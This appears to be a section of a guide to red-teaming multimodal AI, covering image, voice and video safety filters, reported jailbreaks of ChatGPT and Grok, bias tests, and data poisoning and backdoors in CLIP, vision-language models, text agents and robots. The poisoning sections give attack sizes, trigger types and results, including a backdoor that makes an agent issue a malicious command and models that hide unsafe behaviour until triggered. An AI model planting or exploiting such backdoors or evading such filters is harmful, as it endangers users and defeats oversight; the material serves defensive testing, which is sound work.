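The fourth check examines the generated image before the user sees it. Testers should look for violations in small background details and in any text within the image, and should request the same forbidden subject as a photograph, a cartoon and a diagram. Even a perfect check would pass an inoffensive, realistic picture of a meeting that never took place, unless policy banned the subject altogether.

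Individual checks can also miss failures that span several edits, pictures or users. A user might make ten small edits, each acceptable compared with the last, and end with a picture that the system would have refused to make at the start. Images 2.0 introduced a thinking mode that can use material from the web and make several pictures from one request, so testers have to consider pictures that are harmful only as a set. Images 2.5 added templates and shared prompts, so the person who wrote a request may not be the person who receives the result.

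OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 shows how much the layers overlap. OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to break its policies and used an automated grader to decide which images violated them. It then checked whether the prompt layer, the image layer or both would have caught each violating image. The table is calculated from the card's totals.

| Violating images caught by | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
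|---|---|---|
| Both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Image layer only | 129 | 184 |
| Prompt layer only | 60 | 49 |
| Neither layer | 27 | 58 |
| All violating images | 685 of 3,112 generated | 464 of 6,944 generated |

In instant mode, the image layer missed 87 violating images and the prompt layer missed 156. If the two layers failed independently, both would miss about 87 × 156 ÷ 685 ≈ 20 images; they actually both missed 27. For thinking mode, the same calculation gives 107 × 242 ÷ 464 ≈ 56, and the actual number was 58. The layers' misses overlap about as much as chance would predict, or somewhat more, but each layer catches many images that the other misses. However, the test used a fixed set of prompts, and an attacker who can keep trying will look for requests that both layers miss.

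Thinking mode produced violating images less often because OpenAI trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. However, 12.5% of the violating images it did produce escaped both layers, compared with 3.9% in instant mode. About 99% of all attempts ended safely in both modes, so a developer who looked only at the filters would overestimate the relative danger of thinking mode.

How much a product relies on its filters also depends on the subject. Images 2.5 let through only about 1% of the hostile prompts in OpenAI's test overall. With the GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model, 87.7% of the prompts meant to produce hateful images led to a safe picture, and the safety stack blocked most of the rest. Of the prompts meant to produce sexual images, only 10.4% led to a safe picture, and the stack blocked 89.1%. A way round the filters would therefore matter far more for sexual content than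 for hateful content.

Other companies' generators differ in similar ways. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives Google's Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52% on a benchmark of harmful image requests, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 a rate of 40%. Nano Banana Pro tended to produce a milder version of what was requested. Seedream 4.5 tended to block requests outright, but when one got past its filters, the image was often highly toxic or disturbing. For a generator like Seedream, testers need to record how bad each failure is as well as how often failures occur.

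Outside researchers have found ways past OpenAI's checks several times. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the security company discovered on 1 January 2026 that it could get sexualised images of fictitious and real people from ChatGPT, and told OpenAI four weeks later. Malwarebytes, another security company, writes that Mindgard sent another report in May and published its findings on 22 June, apparently without having had a reply. OpenAI later told the BBC that it uses multiple safeguards.

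The BBC reported on a weakness that is especially hard for the first check, the one on requests, to catch. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* describes how slight changes to a light-hearted request produced graphic violence and sexualised pictures, although the wording asked for neither. The request check had nothing explicit to detect, and the output check evidently failed too, since the pictures reached the researchers. In October, the news aggregator gen-ai.news reported another method that produced nude images from OpenAI's and Google's generators with some consistency.

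In TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence calls the contest between attackers and developers a "cat-and-mouse game". A filter adjusted to stop one wording may miss a similar one, so a red team needs to repeat old attacks and try close variants after every fix and release.

OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) appeared on 4 November, only eight weeks after the card for Images 2.5. The new version makes short GIF animations, edits more precisely and works 50% faster. The animations need new tests because a series of acceptable frames can form an unacceptable scene. OpenAI's users now create 4 billion images a week, so a failure rate of one in a million would produce 4,000 bad images a week.

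### Grok and edited photographs

In early 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people. Malwarebytes reports tests in which 45 of 55 prompts (82%) produced sexualised images, and a later round in which 29 of 43 (67%) did. With so few prompts, the drop could plausibly be due to chance.

A tester could find a weakness of that size without ingenuity. At a success rate of 82%, three independent attempts would produce at least one failure more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.18³ ≈ 0.994). In the ChatGPT cases, by contrast, researchers had to find a way round checks that usually worked. The rate does not show whether xAI omitted such a test, ran it and accepted the result, or did not regard the images as violations. A red team could have prevented the first. In the other two cases, the test would have worked, and the problem would have been the policy or the decision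 to release.

The episode also shows that testing text prompts alone is not enough. A photograph of a clothed person is acceptable, and so are many requests to change someone's clothes, so testers have to try the two together, using pictures of real people who have agreed to take part. They should repeat the test after each fix and through every route to the model, because a restriction in one app may not apply in another.

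The European Union has since banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. According to the European Commission, the ban began to apply in December 2026. A red team should test whether a general image editor can do this too, even though it isn't advertised for that purpose.

### Bias that no single picture reveals

All these checks cover one picture or request at a time, but some harm to ordinary users appears only across many pictures. In Microsoft's gender-bias test, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the image generator gender-neutral prompts, such as one about a secretary talking to a boss. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people's genders by hand.

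Fifty images are enough to detect a strong bias. If 40 of them showed the secretary as a woman, the 95% confidence interval for the generator's true rate would be about 67% to 89%, well above half. If 30 did, the interval would be about 46% to 72%, and the generator might be depicting men and women equally often. Bullwinkel and colleagues published four representative pictures but not the counts, so their account explains the method but does not show how biased the generator was.

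Testers also need a standard to compare the count with, such as an equal split or the actual share of women among secretaries in a given country. A generator that matches the actual share could still strengthen a stereotype, and one that produces an equal split could misrepresent the occupation. The labels are also subjective, because they record how a person in a picture looks to the labeller. Hand labelling at least makes that judgement visible, and a second labeller could check it. An automatic classifier would be faster but might have its own biases.

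The user in this test has done nothing wrong and may not notice a problem. Blocking any one of the 50 pictures would make no sense, since a female secretary and a male boss are ordinary. The fix has to come from the model's training or from how the product handles prompts that don't specify gender, and the team then has to run the whole set again.

### Dangerous knowledge inside a picture

A labelled diagram that explains how to make a poison can be more dangerous than a gory scene. In April 2026, OpenAI tested whether Images 2.0 could produce pictures, such as infographics, that would help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert examined the results and judged that a few were accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it would use for a model with high biological capability.

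For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted existing biology and cybersecurity tests for language models. The model had to generate a picture containing its visible reasoning and a final answer. OpenAI graded only the answer, using the original test's criteria. Neither Images 2.5 model reached the "High" threshold in OpenAI's framework for severe risks, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. Testing for cybersecurity was a change, since OpenAI had argued in April that an image model could not create and run code in a way that would allow cyberattacks at scale.

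The test can show that a model can give correct technical answers in pictures alone. Its questions and grading came from language-model tests, so it also allows a rough comparison between image models and language models. Asking the image model to show its reasoning lets it work through a problem that it might fail if it had to draw the answer at once.

A low score is harder to interpret. The model may lack the knowledge, draw the right answer illegibly, or run out of room for the reasoning. Grading only the answer also fails a picture that has several useful steps but a wrong conclusion, and gives full marks to a lucky answer that follows poor reasoning. In practice, an attacker could have a text model do the reasoning and use the image model only to illustrate it.

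Questions with short answers also fail to measure what a picture adds. A diagram may help a novice by showing how parts fit together, even if a text model could have given the same information in words. The April test came closer to measuring that danger, but it depended on expert judgement, and OpenAI gave no rate for the harmful results. A stronger evaluation would use both methods and have experts compare a picture with a written answer to the same request.

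OpenAI also tested the monitor meant to block such pictures. It assembled 772 images in this risk category for Images 2.0 and found that the monitor performed about as well as its equivalent for text. The test did not measure how readily the model produces such pictures.

### Voices that people recognise or trust

GPT-4o on rare occasions imitates the user's voice by accident. The same ability would make it easy for fraudsters to impersonate people if the product let users upload a clip of someone's voice and have the model speak in it. OpenAI allowed only preset voices, recorded with voice actors, and used those recordings as the ideal answers in training. The model still sometimes departed from the preset voice, so OpenAI relied on its voice classifier to detect this and end the conversation.

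OpenAI tested the classifier on other preset voices, on clips in which the model had copied a voice from its input, and on an assortment of human voices. Two measures describe the results:

precision = correct alarms ÷ all alarms

recall = deviations caught ÷ all deviations

The classifier's precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, and its recall was 1.0 in both cases. It therefore caught every meaningful deviation in the test, but about one alarm in 25 was false in English and about one in 20 in other languages. OpenAI acknowledges that its moderation may cut off more non-English conversations than necessary.

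Precision would probably be lower in real use, because it depends on how common deviations are. Suppose half the test conversations contained a deviation. With perfect recall, a precision of 0.96 would then mean false alarms in about 4.2% of normal conversations (0.04 ÷ 0.96). If only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a deviation, there would be about 42 false alarms for each correct one, and precision would fall to about 2%. The real proportions may differ, but this is why a red team should measure false alarms on ordinary conversations separately. The perfect recall applies only to the deviations that OpenAI included and counted as meaningful.

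Speech in the correct preset voice can still be harmful. For most of its audio tests, OpenAI scored only a transcript of the reply, which can leave out background noises and sound effects. Its check for erotic and violent speech also used a transcript, in this case of what the user had said. Testers have to listen to the output because a threat and a joke can have the same transcript. OpenAI also built filters to block music and told the first limited release of the voice mode not to sing at all, which gives testers another restriction to test.

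Microsoft's scam demonstration shows how far harm can depend on the way a system is used. The testers connected a language model to speech recognition and a synthetic voice with an adjustable tone. They got the model to accept the aim of deceiving someone and gave it information about persuasion. Bullwinkel and colleagues present the demonstration as a proof of concept. It establishes that the parts work together, but they give no figures on how many people would believe the caller or hand over money.

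A voice classifier like GPT-4o's would not have stopped this scam, because the caller did not need to sound like anyone in particular. An approved voice might even have been more convincing because it was pleasant. Many of the sentences in such a call would also pass a content filter, because an honest bank employee could say them. Testers have to judge the whole conversation, including what the caller is trying to obtain and whether the model should have stopped helping. They can do this with colleagues who have agreed to play the victim, using invented accounts and no real money.

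### Video and the problem of time

In early 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues listed the new risks of video generators among the questions red teams had yet to answer. OpenAI had already released its generator Sora. The company's *Sora System Card*, from December 2024, describes a model that could make clips of up to 20 seconds from text, images or other videos, and let users remix and blend their own material. All the tests for edited photographs apply to such a product, and testers also have to check every combination of clips, because joining two harmless videos may create a false record.

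The main difference between video and still images is time. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) explains how the video company Runway prepared for models that show a video while they are still generating it. Runway can check an ordinary generator's finished video before anyone watches it, but the user of a live generator is already watching. Runway therefore checks the input quickly, sends frames from the stream to a moderation model, and halts the stream if it finds a problem. It then checks the whole video before the user can download or share it.

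Runway designed the system to scan frames in under half a second. At 24 frames a second, a half-second delay would let the user see 12 frames before the stream stopped. That may matter far more for a violent scene shown to a child than for a fraudulent advertisement. A red team should therefore measure both whether the system stops harmful material and how long the material stays on screen. It should also record the screen during the test, because users can do the same to keep and share a clip that the final check would have blocked.

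The last check is needed because a frame can look acceptable alone and be harmful in context. Two people standing close together may be about to embrace or to fight, and only the sequence shows which. Testers need pairs of videos that share most of their frames but differ in meaning, to tell whether the system responds to the events or to a single suspicious image. They also need lawful scenes that look alarming for a moment, such as a stage fight or a medical demonstration, because a live system that stops too readily will interrupt people who have done nothing wrong.

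## Testing before deployment: data, training and fine-tuning

A check on live video can stop a picture only after the model has begun to generate it. The weaknesses that lead to such pictures often arise much earlier, when the developer chooses the training data, trains the model and adapts it for a product. Majumdar and colleagues divide an AI system's life into seven stages and want red teams to work in all of them.

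| Stage | What the red team should question |
|---|---|
| Inception | Whether the problem needs AI, whom the system could harm and what it must never do |
| Design | How the parts might interact badly and how people might misuse or over-rely on the system |
| Data | Where the data came from, who can alter them and whom they under-represent |
| Development | The security of the code, the training process and any downloaded models or libraries |
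| Deployment | How the system handles updates, failed updates, heavy load and real users |
| Maintenance | Whether anyone would notice a gradual loss of accuracy, fairness or safety |
| Retirement | What data remain in backups and which other systems still depend on this one |

System-level red teaming covers all seven stages, while model-level red teaming probes the model for its limits and unexpected behaviour. Majumdar and colleagues want each to guide the other. For example, if model testers find that a model follows instructions written in images, system testers should check which products accept images from untrusted sources.

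The data and development stages matter especially for multimodal models because that is when a model learns which pictures and sounds belong with which words.

### How a false caption can move a picture

CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, learned from captioned pictures collected from the internet. It has two networks: f turns an image into an embedding, and g does the same for a caption. For an image a and its caption b, training increases the inner product

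⟨f(a), g(b)⟩

which is large when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Training also reduces the inner product between the image and captions that belong to other images. Matching pairs therefore move together and mismatched ones move apart. To classify a new photograph, CLIP compares it with descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

This procedure does not check whether captions are true. If the data pair photographs of a toadstool with captions about an edible mushroom, training pulls their embeddings together as it would for any other pair. This does not always change how the model represents the photographs. Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that the model can also fit a false pair by moving only the caption's embedding. When the picture's embedding does move, every product that uses the image network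 inherits the error.

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Targeted poisoning makes the model misjudge one specific input, such as a particular photograph. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears when any input contains a trigger, such as a phrase, a small patch on a picture or an object in front of a robot's camera. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data, controlling the training process or distributing altered copies of a model.

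Training data can also be contaminated by accident. A dataset collected from the web may contain wrong captions, illegal images, or too few pictures of some groups of people. Such contamination tends to cause errors that ordinary tests can find, whereas a backdoor may cause no errors until its trigger appears.

### Does the number or the share matter?

Poisoning a model can take very few training examples. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a public collection of about 3 million captioned web images, with 0.01% of the image-caption pairs (about 300) poisoned. Adding a small patch to a picture then made the models assign it to the attacker's chosen category about half the time. Three poisoned pairs were enough to make a model misclassify one chosen picture in 40% of attempts. Neither attack significantly reduced the models' ordinary accuracy.

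They also kept the number of poisoned images at 300 while varying the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million. The backdoor stayed about equally strong, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With only 75 poisoned images, it weakened once the dataset reached 2 million. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which tests poisoned captions, reports a similar pattern. Success rose quickly with the number of poisoned samples and then levelled off, and a noisier dataset required more poisoned samples.

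In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested data poisoning on 72 text models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

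Backdoors that trigger more complex behaviour than gibberish seem to need more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the training text, roughly half a million documents, to make a text agent issue a malicious command on the user's computer. When the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path, their largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, it did so on 10.5%. In a single training run with the rare string, reducing the poison to 2,500 documents cut the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%.

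That is ten times as many documents as the gibberish attack needed, and they had very little effect. Hu and colleagues kept the total amount of text constant, so the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It does show that a team should not treat 250, or any other number, as a general threshold.

For a model's overall quality, the share clearly matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of text models that differed only in whether some of the training text was corrupt. They compared each pair's perplexity on clean text, a measure that rises as a model's predictions get worse. If s is the corrupted share, the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

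Δ ≈ C × sᵃ

where C and a come from fitting a curve to the results. Under standard smooth assumptions, a would be 2, and doubling the corrupted share would quadruple the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of damage. A backdoor requires enough consistent examples, while the effect of general corruption depends on its share of the data. If captions behave like text, a thousand unrelated errors matter much less among a billion pairs than among a million, but a few hundred coordinated errors may matter almost as much in the larger dataset as in the smaller one.

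### Backdoors in vision-language models and robots

Recent experiments have moved from models that classify pictures to models that answer questions about them. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares 12 attacks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Each attack poisoned about 1% of the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, selected dataset. When the trigger included text, most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Triggers that altered only the picture were less reliable. One made LLaVA refuse harmless requests 97.3% of the time and Qwen 64.3%, while another never made LLaVA refuse.

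Ordinary safety tests could make a backdoored model look safer than the original if the tester doesn't know the trigger. Before poisoning, LLaVA complied with 35.6% of the benchmark's harmful requests. After one attack with a text trigger, it complied with none of them when the trigger was absent and 99.7% when it was present.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make a robot carry out a different task from the one requested, rather than just fail. They poisoned 1% of the demonstrations and tested four robot models in simulation. When the trigger object was in view, the robot completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of cases on average, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method. Without the trigger, its success rate at normal tasks fell by only 3.8 percentage points.

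The researchers then tested the attack on a real robot arm, using two poisoned demonstrations and 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. An extra blue cup on the table served as the trigger. The arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed the requested task in 72. A red team should record both outcomes, because a robot that drops what it is carrying poses a different hazard from one that reliably performs the attacker's task. These results assume an attacker who has full access to the model and controls its fine-tuning and some of the data.

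### Safety lost through new inputs and fine-tuning

A developer can also weaken a model's safety without any poisoned data. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that, across four open models, the refusal rate for unsafe requests was about 32 percentage points lower when the requests were multimodal than when they were text. Two LLaVA models refused less than 5% of multimodal requests, and the two stronger models' refusal rates fell from about 80% for text to just under 50%. *SafeMT* (2025) likewise reports that every model it covers except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision was safer on text-only questions. GPT-4o scored nearly the same on text and speech, so a gap this large is avoidable, at least with clean synthetic speech.

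These comparisons give different inputs to the same finished model. They show that its refusals do not fully extend to pictures, but not whether adding vision weakened its refusals of written requests. To find out, a tester would have to give the language model the same written requests before and after the developer connects it to an image encoder.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) gives two reasons for the gap. Unsafe multimodal examples are much harder to collect than unsafe text, so developers have less to train on. The parts of a model that process images or sound can also be poorly aligned with the internal signal that leads it to refuse. This second problem can make the model more likely to refuse harmless pictures too.

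Fine-tuning is riskier in one respect, because it can change how the model treats every type of input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* describes the problem in models that process speech, and *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) does so for agents that work with images. Neither title implies hostile intent. A company might train a model on its own product photographs and, as a side effect, cause it to stop refusing some requests it used to refuse.

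The effect of fine-tuning on safety depends on the training examples. Pan and colleagues gave MiniCPM-o text-only safety training, which also reduced harmful answers to pictures and speech. *SafeMT* found that fine-tuning LLaVA models to work with a safety moderator made them safer in conversation. Deliberately harmful examples have the opposite effect. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface. A customer who fine-tunes a model therefore can't rely on the safety results its developer published for the original.

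### What a model may reveal about its training data

Testers look for two kinds of leak. Kapoor and colleagues define membership inference as finding out whether a particular item was in the training data, and model inversion as reconstructing training data without knowing its contents beforehand. Either leak could breach a hospital patient's privacy. Just confirming that someone's scan was in a rare-disease dataset may reveal their diagnosis.

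Poisoning can make leaks much worse. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on three vision-language models, each trained on 200,000 examples. The attacker selected 100 of those examples and added 100 poisoned samples for each, or 10,000 in all. The extraction rate for the selected secrets rose from 1–7% to 98%, while the models' accuracy on ordinary validation questions did not change. A privacy test on a clean model may therefore be a poor predictor of leaks from a later version trained on data from new contributors.

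The three models take in pictures but produce only text, so they could reveal private details associated with a photograph but could not reproduce the photograph itself. Image generators need a separate test that compares their output with the training pictures, and voice generators need a similar comparison with their training recordings. GPT-4o's occasional imitation of a user's voice was a different failure, because the model copied a voice from the conversation. Kapoor and colleagues' 2025 survey lists no research on model inversion across modalities, so a team testing for it has few established methods to use.

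### Is cross-modal poisoning the most severe attack?

In *Stress-testing multimodal AI applications is a new frontier for red teams*, written for IBM, Owen-Jackson calls cross-modal data poisoning "arguably the most severe" form of attack, because a major vulnerability could force the developer to retrain the entire model on new data. This judgement of severity relies on the assumption that repair could require full retraining.

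The evidence is mixed on whether further training on clean data removes the effects of poisoning. Huang and colleagues trained a backdoored robot model on clean data for 5,000 more steps, and its success at the attacker's task fell only from 86.4% to 73.4%. Its success at normal tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' text agent survived three kinds of clean training after pre-training, the initial stage. Fine-tuning worked better against poison meant to make text models favour one option over another. It removed more than 85% of the effect in the larger models covered by *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). A general preference may be easier to train away than behaviour tied to a trigger, because clean examples can contradict the preference directly but rarely include the trigger.

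There may be alternatives to full retraining. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) explores removing backdoors from CLIP models after training. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) proposes a way to stop false image-caption pairs from affecting the model during training. At intervals, the method matches each image with the most similar caption in a large random pool instead of its own. An accurately captioned image usually gets a caption similar to its original, while a poisoned image is separated from its false caption.

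Owen-Jackson's attacker has access to both training data and systems. Few outsiders have that much access, but some attacks need much less. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, includes an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs, for around $60. That would be roughly 40,000 pairs, far more than the 300 in Carlini and Terzis's experiment. The estimate covers only getting material into the dataset. A developer's filters might still remove it, and it might not produce the behaviour the attacker wants.

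OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it did most of its effective testing and mitigation after pre-training, because filtering the data could not address nuanced harms that depend on context. This is a good reason to look for everyday misuse, such as a harmless picture used in a fraud, mainly at later stages. It is a weaker reason to wait until then to look for backdoors, because OpenAI was discussing the limits of content filters, and later tests can miss a backdoor if nobody tries the trigger.

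Cross-modal poisoning is among the hardest attacks to detect and repair, but it is not necessarily the most severe. Severity depends on how likely an attack is and what it does to people, as well as on what the developer must spend on retraining. An attacker can already make an agent send out private files by hiding an instruction in a web page, without any access to the agent's training. For a company that buys a finished model, attacks of that kind deserve most of the testing time. A company that trains on public data, or lets outsiders contribute demonstrations for a robot, has much more reason to test for poisoning.

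### Four tests and the access they need

| Test | What it can find | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance review | Untrusted sources, unexplained changes and gaps in records | Dataset records and samples, filter rules, and a list of downloaded models and libraries |
| Controlled poisoning of a small copy | How much poison gets past the filters and affects training | Training code, sample data, computing power and an isolated environment |
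| Trigger search | Hidden behaviour in a trained model | Many queries to the model, and preferably its internal embeddings |
| Checkpoint comparison | Safety lost or gained during a stage of training | Saved versions from before and after that stage |

A provenance review traces where each dataset came from, who could alter it and what the developer removed. It should also cover models the developer downloaded, which may carry a backdoor from someone else's training. OpenAI says it made digital fingerprints of images whose owners had opted out of training, then used them to remove every copy from GPT-4o's dataset. But fingerprints work only for material the developer already knows about, and Carlini and Terzis warn that tools for removing duplicates were never designed to stop an attacker.

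Filters also have to be very accurate. Suppose an attacker plants 5,000 documents and needs 250 to get through. A filter that catches 90% of them leaves 500, twice as many as the attack requires. It would have to catch more than 95% to stop the attack.

Controlled poisoning can show whether a filter is that good. The team adds known poisoned items to a copy of the data, runs the normal filters and trains a small model that it will never release. Training one CLIP model on 3 million image-text pairs took Carlini and Terzis about 100 GPU hours. Because results varied between runs, they trained eight models for each data point in their detailed comparisons. Testing one setting this way would take about 800 GPU hours.

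A small copy can also make the process look safer than it is. In the same experiments, a model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million did so consistently. Hu and colleagues also found that attack success rose with size, from 13.1% in their smallest agent to 92.7% in their largest. If a small copy doesn't acquire the backdoor, the team should repeat the test at two or three larger sizes before drawing conclusions about the full model.

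Outsiders can search for triggers if they can send the model enough requests. For a vision-language model, *BackdoorVLM*'s results suggest starting with text, then trying text and images together. For a robot, testers should add and remove ordinary objects while keeping the instruction the same. Testers may not need to guess the exact trigger, because the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agent worked almost equally well with file paths that were not in the poisoned data.

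Testers with access to the model's embeddings can also look for a backdoor by checking whether a patch or object makes the embeddings of unrelated pictures more similar, though no team can try every possible trigger. In Carlini and Terzis's backdoored model, unrelated pictures containing the trigger patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pictures.

In a checkpoint comparison, testers give the same requests to versions of the model saved before and after a change, such as adding an encoder or fine-tuning on a customer's data. The requests should test for over-refusal as well as harmful answers, in every modality that both versions accept. OpenAI gave outside testers versions of GPT-4o from several stages of development, but few other outsiders get such access.

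The choice of checkpoints also matters. Hu and colleagues' agent seldom issued the malicious command straight after pre-training, because it had not yet learned the format of agent requests and replies. A team that tested only that version would probably have missed the backdoor. It became apparent after the first round of fine-tuning, when the success rate in the largest agent reached 92.0%. The rate was 91.3% after the next stage and 92.7% after the last, so a team that compared only these three versions would have found almost no change.

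## How findings are measured and judged

When a tester gets an image generator to produce a bad picture, the developer needs to know whether the picture breaks the rules, how often the system would produce another like it, how much harm it could do, and what it implies about untested requests. A single percentage cannot answer all of these questions. For example, a 1% failure rate may mean that a system fails at random once in a hundred tries, or that it fails every time on one request in a hundred.

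### Whether a violation is real

A grader has to decide whether each output breaks policy. The April test of Images 2.0 produced 3,112 images in instant mode alone, so OpenAI used a model as the grader, had it judge each image ten times and took the consensus. Repetition reduces random errors, but it doesn't help when the grader makes the same mistake every time, for instance because it doesn't recognise a hateful symbol in the background.

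The grader's most troublesome errors are the violating images it passed. It judged 685 images to be violations and the other 2,427 to be acceptable. If 1% of the images it passed were actually violations, there would be 24 more violating images, and any that the filters also missed would add to the 27 that OpenAI counted as escaping both layers. People therefore need to review a random sample of the images a grader passes as well as those it flags. For Images 2.5, OpenAI warns that automated labels may contain errors but gives no error rate.

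A classifier that works well as a filter can give inaccurate counts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers that model's image generator, describes a classifier that predicts whether an uploaded picture shows a realistic adult or child. OpenAI tuned it to treat borderline cases as children, which is sensible when the aim is to block risky edits. It recognised 97% of the children, but only 80% of the pictures it labelled as children showed one. The test set had 1,113 pictures of children, so the classifier must have applied the label about 1,350 times (1,113 × 0.97 ÷ 0.80). A team that used it to count those pictures would overestimate the number by about a fifth.

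Human judgement is the usual standard for checking an automated judge, but people also disagree with each other. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, warn that reviewers without written scoring rules may reach different verdicts on the same exchange. They describe the practice at Scale AI, which sells red teaming and supplied some of the outside testers for GPT-4o's image generator. Its graders score the request before reading the response, because a request looks more malicious after a dangerous answer than after a harmless one. The paper covers cyberattacks, but this bias could easily affect image testing too. A rater who has just seen a bloody image may read an ambiguous request as a deliberate attempt to get it.

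Pictures give raters further reasons to disagree. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmful graphic violence from violence shown for creative, educational or documentary purposes, and bullying from self-deprecating humour. It adds that some harassment is apparent only to the person it targets. A picture of an ordinary front door may be a threat to the woman who lives there, but a rater could not know that from the picture alone.

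The rate at which raters agree can also mislead when violations are rare. If two raters each flag five pictures out of 100, but never the same ones, they agree on 90 pictures without agreeing on a single violation. A team should report agreement on the flagged pictures separately and look into each disagreement, since some may call for a clearer rule and others for a rater who knows the language or culture.

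### Many requests once, or one request many times

If each attempt has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models Images 2.5 uses, had an unsafe-output rate of 1.09% on OpenAI's hostile prompts. This rate is the share of test prompts for which a violating output would reach the user. If 20 independent attempts each had a 1.09% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9891²⁰ ≈ 0.197, or about 20%.

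An average failure rate of 1.09% means a roughly 20% chance of at least one failure when someone sends 20 different prompts chosen at random from the same test. The chance may be lower when someone sends one randomly chosen prompt 20 times, because some prompts may fail more often than others. If every prompt had a 1.09% chance of failing each time, 20 attempts would still produce a failure about 20% of the time. But if 1.09% of the prompts always failed and the rest never did, retrying would make no difference, and the chance would stay at 1.09%. Any mixture of these two cases falls in between. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more than 20% of the time.

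OpenAI's bias tests of GPT-4o show how much results can differ between prompts. When the prompt asked for a person without specifying gender, 79% of the people drawn were men. OpenAI generated 20 images for each prompt, so if every prompt had a 21% chance of producing a woman per image, about 99% of the prompts would have produced at least one woman (1 − 0.79²⁰ ≈ 0.99). Only 46% of the prompts produced both men and women. More than half gave the same gender all 20 times, so the average of 79% describes few prompts well.

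A red team that finds a failure should repeat the same request many times, and report how many prompts ever fail separately from how often each of those prompts fails. Repeating prompts does not cover any new requests, however. The 6,944 images from Images 2.0's thinking mode came from the same 3,112 prompts, which OpenAI ran again because the first run had produced so few violations. The extra runs gave a better estimate of how many bad images the filters catch.

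### Images 2.5 and the meaning of zero

The next table gives the unsafe-output rates that OpenAI published in September 2026. They apply to the whole product, after the checks on requests, uploads and finished images have run.

| Policy area | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
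| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
| Other, such as religious figures | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

OpenAI compared the models prompt by prompt with McNemar's test. The test uses only the prompts on which two models had different results, and shows whether those results favour one model more than chance would explain. No difference in the table is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The overall fall from 1.64% to 1.09% is encouraging, but neither it nor the rise for wrongdoing establishes a change in how many violations reach users.

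The evidence for a change in the models' own behaviour is stronger. Images 2.0 responded to 75.2% of the hostile prompts with a safe picture, Sunburst to 77.0% and Flare to 79.4%, and both increases are significant. The share of prompts that the safety stack blocked fell from 23.1% for Images 2.0 to 21.9% for Sunburst and 19.2% for Flare, so the new models depend slightly less on their filters.

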